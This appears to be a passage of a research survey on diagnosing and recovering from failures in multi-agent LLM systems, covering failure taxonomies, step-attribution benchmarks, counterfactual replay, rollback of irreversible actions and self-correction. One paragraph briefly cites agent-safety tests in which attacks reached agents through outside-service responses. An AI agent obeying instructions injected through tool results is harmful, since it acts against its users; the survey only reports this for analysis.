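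Three annotators independently labelled 15 of the traces, with a kappa of 0.88, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, this kappa means that two annotators agreed 94% of the time. That is high, but 15 traces is a small sample, and people can agree on a label without knowing what caused the failure. Cemri and colleagues then had a language model label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.77. The shares in the table come from this larger set.

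The shares show how labels divide among the groups, not how often systems fail. A system that fails once in a thousand runs could have the same shares as one that fails every second run. The traces also come from open frameworks working on test problems, because the makers of closed systems do not release theirs.

Many labels also occur in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to both successful and failed runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. The gap was much larger for incorrect checking, which occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. This gap does not prove that bad checks caused the failures, since agents have more chances to approve a wrong result when a run has already gone wrong.

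MAST suits the design with an orchestrator and a shared store fairly well, because the systems it was based on had both. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three of its modes (lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) do not arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own private context. MAST can also help designers who never locate a decisive step. Cemri and colleagues, for example, improved results by 9.4% and 15.6% with two design changes. But the currency error could count as withheld information, a failure to ask for clarification or a missing check, and none of these labels shows whether the decisive step was step 0 or step 2.

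### Naming the step from the log

The benchmark Who&When (2025) tests whether a language model can find the agent and step that caused a failure. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. It compares three search methods. The model can read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it finds the error, or decide which half contains the error and keep halving. For a log of 64 steps, the first method takes one model call, the second takes up to 64, and the third takes six.

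The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step that caused it. The agent is easier to identify because there are fewer agents than steps to choose from. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also points out that a diagnosis can be wrong about the step but right about the agent, because one agent usually takes several steps.

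These results are now mainly of historical interest. *AgenTracer* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on failures labelled using reruns and planted faults, and it beat much larger models from 2025 by up to 18% on Who&When. Later methods do better without special training.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) is a much larger test, with 12,326 failed runs. To create them, researchers replayed successful runs exactly up to some step, inserted an error there and let the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure. The label for the faulty step therefore rests on an intervention rather than on a person's reading of the log. However, planted errors may look different from the ones agents make themselves.

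*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on all 184 logs of Who&When and on 300 text runs from the newer test. The table shows the results with GLM-5.2. The agent scores for planted errors come from the 89 runs with several agents.

| Method | Natural errors: agent | Natural errors: step | Planted errors: agent | Planted errors: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
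| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Search by halves | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| Best score among four other 2026 methods | 63.6% | 43.5% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Even newer models find the step in fewer than one case in five when they read the whole log at once. Most of DeFA's improvement comes from how it organises the reading. It first identifies which earlier results each step used, then marks suspicious steps and traces where their content came from and what later agents did with it. Finally, it infers which correction would have prevented the failure, without testing it.

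One of the logs shows why the links matter. An agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table, and the answer at step 19 was five shared films instead of six. Comparing step 16 with the table reveals the mistake. When Deng and colleagues removed the links from the final decision but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

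However, the older method, which reads the whole log at once, often comes close. It picked a step within three of the right one in 68.5% of cases, compared with 71.7% for DeFA, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it did slightly better than DeFA on that measure. This may be enough for an engineer who will read the surrounding entries anyway, but an automatic repair needs the exact step.

Long logs remain the main weakness. On Who&When logs with 33 to 130 steps, DeFA identified the right step in only 17.2% of cases, which was still better than the other methods. Some logs are too long to fit in a context window, so *SAFARI* (2026) gives the investigating model tools to search the log and read parts of it.

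### What the investigator knows

The faulty step is much easier to find when the right answer is known. In run B, 360,000 divided by 300,000 is 1.2, which is also the exchange rate, so a currency error is the obvious explanation to check. A company seldom has the right answer, or the healthy run that REPA needs to locate a faulty agent.

Deng and colleagues give DeFA only the task and the failed log. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) explicitly withholds the correct answer. Its method checks handovers between agents to see whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired it. In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake goes into the final answer. On 1,228 failed runs in five groups, BLADE identified the right step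 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than the same model did by just reading the whole log. Adding information about which steps depended on which gave mixed results, and examining the handovers added another 2.4 to 3.4 points.

But both methods start with a run that is known to have failed. Every entry in run B has the status "success", so nobody would investigate until the accountant found the invoice. Knowing the correct answer also doesn't guarantee agreement about the cause. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several models the same final responses and correct answers, and the models disagreed about what kind of failure had occurred.

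### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished log cannot separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. Their example is a set of agent-safety tests in which 84.9% of successful attacks reached the agent through the response of an outside service. That share does not show that such responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the tasks they could classify placed the attack there. After adjusting for other differences, they found no clear evidence that the route mattered.

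The alternative is counterfactual replay, which restores the system to its state just before the suspected step, changes that step, and lets the agents continue. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and counts the step as responsible if at least one of them turns failure into success. This can be misleading because agents behave partly at random. If an agent would succeed 20% of the time just by trying again, five attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one success, even if the original step was harmless.

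Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo. They restore the state before step $t$, replace the agent's action $a_t$ with a proposed correction $a'$, and let the same agent continue $k$ times. They then do the same with the original action. If $S(a)$ is the share of the $k$ continuations that succeed after action $a$, the score in percentage points is

$$100\,\bigl(S(a') - S(a_t)\bigr)$$

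The tasks simulated the back office of an online shop, where software could check every refund to the cent. In one run, an agent had paid a customer's refunds but sent an incomplete email. Most of the diagnosing models chose the email, at step 43, as the step to correct. In most cases, the agent succeeded in all five continuations with the corrected email, compared with one of five for the placebo, which gave the correction a score of 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42. All five continuations then failed, while three of five succeeded with the original action, so this correction scored −60.

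On 62 repeatable failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points. No two models differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. The placebo was necessary because restarting at a random step with the original action led to success 27.7% of the time.

Replay also penalizes a shortcut that works in tests that rely on labels. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of existing benchmarks in which always naming the last step would have been right 67 to 96% of the time. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. Agreement with other models is also a poor substitute for replay. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step on 87% of the failures, more often than any other model, but came eighth in repairing them.

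A replay can succeed even if the changed step was not the earliest cause. In run B, the replay would succeed if an agent converted the price to euros just before step 3, but the orchestrator's omission would remain, and next quarter's report could fail in the same way. To find the decisive error as defined above, an investigator also has to test the earlier steps.

Replay can therefore take a lot of compute. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which studies how agents manage their contexts, reruns a single decision with an edited context rather than the whole task, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. This takes less compute, but it shows only whether the decision changes, and the final answer may still be wrong.

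### What a log must contain

A person needs only the original request and complete log entries to diagnose run B by reading, but replay requires more. The next table lists what has to be saved and why.

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact input to the model, including instructions and any summary of older steps | The agent decides on the basis of a different history |
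| The model's version and settings | Its behaviour changes for unrelated reasons |
| Complete tool results | The tariff service may return a different price today |
| Databases and files as they were before each step | Effects of the original mistake remain after its correction |
| The state of running programs, including random number generators | Copies that look identical behave differently |

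The fourth row matters whenever an agent changes something outside its own context. If the price worker has already saved 0.18 in a company database, correcting only the log leaves the wrong price in the database for the next agent to read. The replay then has to start before the price was saved, or restore the database too.

The item in the last row is easy to overlook. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times. The copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved states did not include the position of the random number generator. Once they did, all 24 matched. The experiment replaced the agent with a fixed program that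 retried failed calls, and the differences never affected the final result, so it is unclear how much they would matter with a real agent.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend replaying the original run unchanged before testing any correction, and reporting how often the copy matches. None of the replay methods they reviewed reports this rate. Exact matches may be impossible with models that a company hosts on its own servers, since these can give different answers to the same input. Investigators then have to repeat both the original and the corrected run many times and compare their success rates.

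Canale and Soulis could check every restored state because they had built the simulated shop themselves. They repeated all earlier actions and confirmed that each result matched the original character for character. A real company cannot resend an email or pay a refund twice to investigate a failure, so it needs recorded results or a safe copy of its systems.

Ordinary monitoring is meant to alert people while a system is running, not to find the step that caused a failure. It may omit the parameters and results of tool calls, as OpenTelemetry does by default. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring multi-agent systems in real time, also looks for hallucinations and signs of attack. But most of the failures it covers belong to the first two MAST groups, and it leaves most of the third, faulty verification, to later work.

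## How do agents use the execution history to recover?

An agent recovers by working out from the log what went wrong, choosing a response that removes the cause, and checking the new result. This is often easy for an explicit error, such as the rejected date in run A, because the error message contains the required format. A silent error, such as the dollar price, has to be detected first, and by then later steps may have used it. Several recent systems with recovery mechanisms outperform their baselines, but in experiments, removing only the reflection component has small or uncertain effects.

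### From an error to a response

A complete recovery has seven steps:

1. Detect that something is wrong, from an error message, a failed check or a lack of progress.
2. Classify the failure, since a timeout and an impossible subtask need different treatment.
3. Locate the cause, which may lie several steps before the visible failure.
4. Choose a response.
5. Carry it out.
6. Check the new result against the original request.
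7. Stop, or return to step 2 with the new evidence.

Agents often fail to check outcomes adequately. *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026) lists causes for 257 cases that agents initially failed to resolve. In 83, the agent went ahead without adequately checking the outcome, and in 47 it missed or mishandled a failed tool call. Locating the cause of a failure is also error-prone. Even the better methods that only read the log find the exact step about half the time.

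The choice of response depends on what has to change before another attempt can succeed:

| Response | Suitable for | Example from the energy report |
|---|---|---|
| Retry unchanged | A temporary fault | The tariff service times out |
| Retry with new parameters | An invalid or incomplete request | The meter database rejects 01/07/2026 |
| Use another tool or worker | A tool that stays unavailable, or a worker without the necessary access | The tariff service is offline, so an agent reads the price from the supply contract |
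| Replan | A subtask that nobody can do as planned | The service has no prices for September, so the orchestrator switches to monthly invoices |
| Roll back | A wrong result that later steps have used | The dollar price is already in the report |

A rollback only removes wrong results, so the agent still has to do something differently after it. *PIVOT* (2026), which presents a method for refining agents' plans, reports that rerunning an agent tends to reproduce the same errors. In the failures examined in the paper, the agent had more often ignored information than lacked it. Fetching more data would not help an agent that ignored what it already had, but an instruction that points to the neglected fact might.

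In run A, one log entry is enough to detect the failure, classify it and find its cause, and the consumption worker resends the call with corrected dates. No other step has used the failed result, so there is nothing to roll back. The worker should still check which months the returned data covers. If it had turned 01/07/2026 into 2026-01-07, the database would have accepted the date and returned data from the wrong period without reporting an error.

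In run B, recovery can start once the accountant has found the invoice and an agent has traced the price back to the instruction that omitted "euros". The consumption from step 1 does not depend on the price, so the system can keep it. The orchestrator adds "euros" to the instruction, and the price worker calls `get_tariff` again and receives 0.15. The last two steps then run again and give 300,000 euros.

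*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* distinguishes correcting the current run from preventing the same mistake in future runs. For run B, preventing a repeat means marking the old price as replaced and adding the currency to the orchestrator's standard instructions.

### Retry budgets and loops

Each failed retry is evidence that the fault is permanent. Suppose a call has failed, the cause is permanent with probability $f$, and a retry gets past a temporary fault with probability $q$. After $k$ failed retries, the chance that the next one succeeds is

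$$\frac{(1-f)(1-q)^k\,q}{f+(1-f)(1-q)^k}$$

With $f=0.2$ and $q=0.7$, the first retry succeeds 56% of the time. After each failure, the chance of success drops, to 38% for the second retry, 19% for the third and 7% for the fourth. Two or three retries are therefore reasonable for a timeout. For a rejected date, $f$ is practically 1, so even one retry of the unchanged call is useless.

Retry limits at different levels multiply. If a worker can try a call three times, the orchestrator can assign the subtask to three workers, and the system can make three plans, then one broken service can receive 27 calls. A limit on total attempts for the whole task prevents this.

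An agent can also get stuck in a loop without any error message, for example by scrolling through a list for an item that isn't there. Ordinary software can detect many loops by comparing recent entries in the log. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, describe such a detector for Minitap, a system that operates mobile phones. It reacts to any of three patterns:

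- The agent takes the same action on the same screen three times within 12 steps.
- Three actions in a row leave the screen unchanged.
- The last eight steps involve no more than two different screens.

If the detector is triggered twice and the agent has not reached a new screen in between, the software marks the current subgoal as failed and requests a new plan.

Training can also reduce loops. Favreau and colleagues cite a training method called DeLoop, which defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same result. For the small model Qwen3-8B, DeLoop lowered the share of tasks with loops from 57.3% to 6.1%.

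One developer surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) described agents that kept calling services after they had solved the task, until they reached a rate limit. A system therefore needs a test for completion as well as a limit on attempts. Neither a loop detector nor a limit would catch the error in run B, because each agent takes one new action and finishes.

### Written lessons and ledgers

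Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) popularised carrying a written lesson into a new attempt. After an attempt fails, a model reads the record of the agent's actions and feedback such as a failed test, then writes a short diagnosis in ordinary language. The agent starts the task again with the diagnosis in its context. The model's weights do not change, so any improvement must come from the added text or from having another attempt. Reflexion's scores come from models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier and are now of historical interest.

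The method depends on feedback that reveals the failure, which run B does not provide. It also suits test environments that researchers can reset between attempts, rather than real systems that can't be reset, such as a company's bank account.

Magentic-One, an orchestrated system from Microsoft, reflects in the middle of a task. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe an orchestrator with two records. The task ledger contains known facts, facts to look up, facts to work out, educated guesses and the plan. The progress ledger contains the orchestrator's answers to five questions, which it asks itself before every action:

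- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

The orchestrator adds one to a counter whenever it finds repetition or no progress. Once the counter exceeds two, the orchestrator stops assigning work, writes down what may have gone wrong and what it has learned, updates the task ledger and makes a new plan. All agents then clear their contexts. If the system runs out of time or attempts, the orchestrator returns its best guess.

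Clearing the contexts removes failed attempts that could mislead the agents, as they misled the models in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but the task ledger remains. If the orchestrator has entered 0.18 there as a verified fact, every new plan will start from the dollar price. In run B, the counter would stay at zero because each step looks like progress.

In 2024, Magentic-One solved 38% of the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, and 32.8% of those in WebArena, which involves using websites. Its accuracy on AssistantBench, another set of web tasks, was 27.7%. These scores are for the whole system, including its web browser and coding agents, so they do not measure the value of replanning.

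### Rollback that keeps the failed output

An ordinary rollback discards the failed attempt along with its effects, so the agent may repeat its mistake. *COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) restores the earlier state but tells the agent about the failure. A separate monitor model checks the output of selected steps while the workflow continues. If the monitor flags an error with high confidence, the system returns to the state before that step and retries it with instructions that include the diagnosis, the constraints the new answer must satisfy, and the failed output as an example of what to avoid. The agent gets only one such correction, which prevents an endless exchange between agent and monitor.

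The tests covered arithmetic problems (GSM-Hard), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP) and writing sentences from given concepts (CommonGen-Hard). The baseline was a workflow that the program AFlow had generated for the same model. With Qwen3-8B doing the tasks and Llama-3.1-8B as the monitor, the average score rose from 69.9% to 74.4%. With Llama in both roles, it rose only from 58.1% to 58.5%.

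Part of this gain only makes up for accuracy lost by using the workflow. On the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B scored 68.1% on its own, 64.0% in the AFlow workflow and 69.9% with COCO, so 4.1 of the 5.9 points gained over the workflow brought the score back to the single model's level.

Liang and colleagues also switched off reflection and step-by-step reasoning:

| Version of COCO | Arithmetic | Python programs | Average |
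|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.8% | 69.2% | 69.0% |
| Reflection only | 68.6% | 68.0% | 68.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 70.0% | 73.0% | 71.5% |
| Both | 69.9% | 74.4% | 72.1% |

Reflection lowered the average by 0.7 points when the model did not reason step by step and raised it by 0.6 points when it did. Either difference could be due to chance. Liang and colleagues suggest that the failed output confuses a model that does not reason through it. This explanation fits the evidence that wrong attempts in the context lower accuracy.

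Even without either component, COCO scored 4.5 points higher than the AFlow workflow on these two tests. Some of that gain may come from giving the worker a second attempt. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the rollback because it did not test COCO without the rollback.

Running the monitor in parallel saves time. A run took 15.0 seconds on average with Llama as the monitor and 22.7 seconds with Qwen, compared with 15.6 seconds for the workflow alone. But later steps may act on a wrong result before the monitor has finished reading it. In the energy report, the monitor might detect that the currency is missing only after another agent has sent the report to the finance director.

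### A separate agent for reflection

In a long task, the agent that chooses the next action may no longer have the early steps in its context. *OS-SYMPHONY* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate agent to remember them. The system operates a desktop computer using screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard. Its orchestrator sees only the most recent turns, while its reflection-memory agent has a short summary of every step and the screenshots it considered important. After each action, the reflection-memory agent judges whether the task is on track, off track, complete or impossible.

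An off-track verdict includes the type of error, which suggests what to do next. If a click missed its target, the problem is in locating buttons on the screen. If the actions worked but the agent keeps repeating the same steps, the orchestrator can ask a search agent to find a tutorial. To look for such loops, software checks whether the last three screens and actions closely match an earlier sequence of three.

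The main test was OSWorld, with 361 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. With GPT-5 and up to 100 steps per task, OS-Symphony solved 65.8%, compared with 62.6% for an earlier system, Agent S3, with the same model. The two systems differ in more than reflection, so that comparison says little about it. An ablation with the smaller GPT-5-Mini is more informative:

| Version | Tasks solved | Tokens | Steps |
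|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 54.4% | 535,000 | 18.5 |
| Reflection on recent turns only | 54.0% | 843,000 | 14.9 |
| Reflection with the long-term record | 58.1% | 900,000 | 15.2 |

Reflection on recent turns used far more tokens and solved no more tasks. With the long-term record, the system's success rate was 3.7 percentage points higher than without reflection. On tasks that involve several programs, where an agent is most likely to need something from much earlier in the run, the gain was larger, from 39.2% to 47.4%. Reflection shortened the runs but increased the number of tokens by 68%, because a second agent read the history at every step.

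A gain of 3.7 points is about 13 tasks, which may be within the normal variation between runs. Yang and colleagues found that the same task often succeeded in one run and failed in another. Counting a task as solved if any of five runs succeeded raised the score to 79.4%. Users would get that benefit only if they could reliably recognise the successful run, but the increase suggests how much of an apparent repair could come from rerunning the task.

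Reflection also seemed to help more when the system could act on it: it added 3.7 points with the search agent and 1.9 without it, although this difference could again be due to chance. If reflection shows that an agent lacks instructions, that helps little unless another agent can find them.

The reflection agent sometimes overlooked small visual details, such as highlighted text, and reported correct actions as failures. In visually complex programs, the system did better without this agent.

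### Reviewing subgoals on a phone

In Minitap, a planner divides the task into subgoals, and a decision agent chooses actions and reports when a subgoal appears complete. The orchestrator reviews that report and either moves on or marks the subgoal as failed. If the subgoal failed, the planner writes a new plan. When all subgoals appear complete, a verifier compares the original request with the current screen to find unfinished work, such as text that the agent typed but never submitted. If something is missing, the verifier returns the task to the planner, at most twice.

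Favreau and colleagues based Minitap's design on the failures of a single agent on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 phone apps. The agent failed 42 of them. In 12 cases it didn't detect that it had entered text incorrectly, and in 5 it repeated a failing action. Minitap catches many of these silent errors by having ordinary software read the text field back and compare it with the intended text.

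In February 2026, Favreau and colleagues reported that Minitap solved all 116 tasks, while the single agent solved 64%. Removing the mechanism that reviews the history for repeated failures lowered the score by 9 points, and removing the check on entered text lowered it by 15. But when they repeated the experiments on a larger scale in November, removing any one recovery mechanism had no statistically significant effect, while removing the division into specialised agents lowered the score by 26 points.

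The recovery mechanisms may still be useful despite the newer result, because they overlap. When one is removed, the final verifier may catch a mistake that the missing mechanism would have caught earlier. Testing this would require removing all of them together. Still, most of the improvement over a single agent seems to come from the division of work rather than from reflection or replanning.

The success rate also depended on the retry budget. In the November runs, the initial version of Minitap succeeded 193 times out of 232, or 83%. In 35 of those successes, it took more actions than AndroidWorld's limit, which the test setup did not enforce. Counting those 35 as failures would lower the success rate to 68%. The median successful run took 4.1 minutes.

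### Choosing where to restart

Ideally, a system restarts a failed run just before the mistake, so that it doesn't repeat the earlier steps that were right. *AgentDebug*, a framework from 2025, examines every step for errors in memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. It then tries to identify the error that led to the failure and gives the agent corrective feedback at that step.

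Its tests used ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), GAIA and WebShop (simulated online shopping). The feedback raised task success by 26% in relative terms, which would take a success rate of 50% to 63%. However, the project's code page, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, gives the increase as "up to 26%". Each agent also got another attempt, so it is unclear from this figure alone how much the diagnosis contributed.

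A 2026 successor, *AgentDebugX* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues), makes a better comparison by allowing each method one rerun of each of 73 failed GAIA tasks. Its system repaired 13, while methods in which the agent corrected itself repaired 4 to 6. The difference probably reflects better diagnosis rather than the extra attempt, but 60 of the 73 tasks still failed. *DoVer* (2025), which tests a diagnosis by intervening in the run, turned 18 to 28% of failed Magentic-One runs into successes, depending on the dataset.

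The first mistake in a log may also be the wrong place to restart. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how the chance of success changed during a failed run by restoring intermediate states and letting the agent continue from each one several times. $V(h_t)$ is the share of these continuations that succeed from $h_t$, the history up to step $t$. They tested two open models on 150 software repair tasks and asked four leading models to mark the errors in the failed runs. $V$ did not fall at 66% of the marked steps.

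An agent can often correct a mistake by itself a few steps later, and sometimes a run is already bound to fail before the step marked as the mistake. The newest models marked mistakes even in 18 of 20 successful runs, so a system that rolled back at every marked mistake would discard a lot of good work.

An invented 20-step run illustrates the trade-off:

| Restart after step | Chance of success, $V$ | Steps left | Steps run per success |
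|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20 | 33 |
| 12 | 50% | 8 | 16 |
| 16 | 5% | 4 | 80 |

The last column shows the expected number of steps to reach a success, which is the steps left divided by the chance of success if attempts are independent and the system can recognise a success. Restarting after step 12 takes the fewest steps on average, even though a fresh start succeeds more often. Estimating $V$ takes many reruns, so this approach is more practical for developers with a test environment than for an agent in the middle of a task.

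### Actions that a rollback cannot undo

All these methods can restore a log, a plan or a context. They cannot reverse what an agent has already done to the outside world. Suppose that before the accountant noticed the error in run B, other agents had acted on the figure:

| Action | What remains after restoring the log | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed the report to the finance director | The email, and any decision based on it | Send a correction |
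| Paid the supplier 360,000 euros | The payment | Request a refund of 60,000 euros |
| Wrote 0.18 to the company's price database | The wrong price | Write 0.15 and mark the old entry as replaced |

Restoring the log can lead the agents to pay twice, because they may no longer have any record of the first payment. Banks normally prevent this with a reference number. An ordinary program that restarts after a crash sends the same number again, and the bank recognises the duplicate. But *ACRFence* (2026) points out that an LLM agent may write a new number when it repeats the step, and the bank then treats the request as a new payment. *ACRFence* collects reports of problems with repeated or leftover actions in 12 agent frameworks. The documentation for one of them, Google's ADK, warns that rewinding a session does not undo its external effects.

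A repeat-safe, or idempotent, operation has the same effect whether the service receives the request once or several times. To make the payment repeat-safe, ordinary software, not the model, should create the reference number from the task and the step, and store it where a rollback cannot erase it. The reference number prevents a duplicate payment but does not correct the amount. If the agent has already paid 360,000 euros, sending a request for 300,000 under the same number will not recover the difference.

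A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state. To return to one safely, the system needs a record of the outside actions it has taken since then. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two designs. The design in *ACRFence* records irreversible actions and checks that record after a restore, so the agent does not repeat them by mistake. The other design, Planarian, saves the local state and stores a compensating action for each change to a remote system, then carries out those actions during a rollback. This works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds.

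Database engineers have used the same idea for decades under the name saga. They divide a long transaction into smaller ones and pair each with an action that reverses it. To compensate for $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$, the system normally runs $o_3^{-1}$, then $o_2^{-1}$, then $o_1^{-1}$. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this to agents and sorts actions into those that the system can compensate fully, partly or not at all. It requires explicit authorisation for the last group. A refund may fully reverse a payment, but a correction only partly reverses an email, because the director has already read the wrong figure.

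Compensation becomes harder when several agents work at once. If another agent has changed the price database since the wrong entry, restoring an old copy would also delete that agent's changes, whereas adding a new entry that corrects only the price would keep them. *ACRFence* lists complaints that the undo function in the code editor Cursor reverted the work of unrelated agents. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. An agent that discovers that the 0.18 price is wrong could then list every email, payment and database entry that depended on it. Only 27 of the 435 works covered in that survey include any rollback mechanism.

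The easiest protection is often to put irreversible actions last. The agents could prepare the report and the payment, compare the price and its currency with the original request, and only then send the email and the money. A person could also approve the payment before it is sent. This slows the task, but if a mistake is found before anything is sent, the agents only need to rerun the affected steps.

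## Can a language model correct its own mistakes without outside evidence?

A language model can sometimes correct its own mistakes without new evidence, such as a tool result or a hint that its answer is wrong. This is called intrinsic self-correction. The model can often fix an answer that it can check against the wording of the task, such as a sentence that has to contain certain words. On other tasks, it corrects some wrong answers but also changes some right answers to wrong ones, and the two effects can cancel out.

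### Noticing, locating and repairing

Suppose the agent at step 3 of the energy report multiplies 0.18 by 2,000,000 and writes 36,000. To correct itself, it has to notice that something is wrong, locate the multiplication as the faulty step, and repair it by writing 360,000. Everything it needs is already in its context. With the currency error in run B, an attentive agent could notice that the tool call names no currency, and so locate the likely fault, but it could not repair the price without asking the tariff service again.

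*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured these abilities separately in three older models, using 500 of the more complex problems from GSM8K, a grade-school maths dataset.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Noticed | Repaired | Repaired when given the model's own guess at the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |

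GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors but repaired only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku repaired more errors than it detected, which is possible because a model can solve a problem again correctly without detecting the original mistake. For both models, a guess at the faulty step made repair less likely, probably because the guess was often wrong. DeepSeek-Chat made too few errors to show a clear effect.

These tests are also easier than real self-correction. Li gave the models only their wrong solutions, so they could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and a model that called every solution wrong would have counted as noticing every error.

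### Repaired answers and spoiled answers

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. It then reviews all its answers, repairs 20% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong at first | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Accuracy falls to 69%, even though the model repairs wrong answers at twice the rate at which it spoils right ones. In general, if $a$ is the accuracy before revision, $c$ the share of wrong answers repaired and $p$ the share of right answers spoiled, the change in accuracy is

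$$\Delta a = (1-a)\,c - a\,p$$

so revision helps only if

$$\frac{c}{p} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) and *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) derived this condition independently. The right-hand side is 2.3 at 70% accuracy and 19 at 95%, so a more accurate model has to be much more selective about changing its answers. With the rates in the table, revision would raise one model's accuracy from 50% to 55% but lower another's from 90% to 83%.

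Repeating the revision does not remove the problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, give the accuracy after $t$ rounds as

$$a_t = U - \alpha^t\,(U - a_0)$$

If $c$ and $p$ stay the same in every round, this is the two-state model of error propagation again, with $U = c/(p+c)$ and $\alpha = 1-p-c$. In the example, $U$ is 67%, so accuracy rises towards 67% if it starts at 50% and falls towards it if it starts at 70%.

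### The early experiments

Several early papers reported large gains from self-correction, including the one that introduced Reflexion. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that some of these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Huang, Chen and colleagues ran the procedure with and without that help, for up to two rounds of revision, on tests including CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

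| Model and test | First answer | Correct answers decide when to stop | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

If the procedure stops as soon as an answer is right, the model cannot change that answer to a wrong one. A request to revise also tells the model that its last answer was wrong, which rules out one option on a multiple-choice question. Without this help, accuracy fell in all four cases. Reitich uses the totals to work out how many right answers became wrong. In the first round on GSM8K, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Only nine answers had been wrong before, so it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones.

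*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) seemed to find the opposite. In its method, one model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, up to four times, with the earlier drafts and criticism in its context. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to the originals 74.6% of the time. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15% to 45%. Its score on maths problems rose from 92.9% to 93.1%.

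The tasks explain much of the difference. A model can find a missing concept by comparing its sentence with the list of required concepts. A dialogue reply has no single right version, so adding detail can please readers with little risk of making it worse. But a faulty calculation can look entirely consistent, and in 94% of the maths cases ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. The gain in maths exceeded 5% when an outside source indicated whether the model's answer was wrong.

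Part of the gain on the sentence task came from a weak first prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved the more detailed instructions from the feedback stage into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1% and used seven model calls instead of one.

### Newer models

Revising their own answers still helps newer models on some tasks and hurts them on others. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on math word problems (GSM8K), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and causal inference. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

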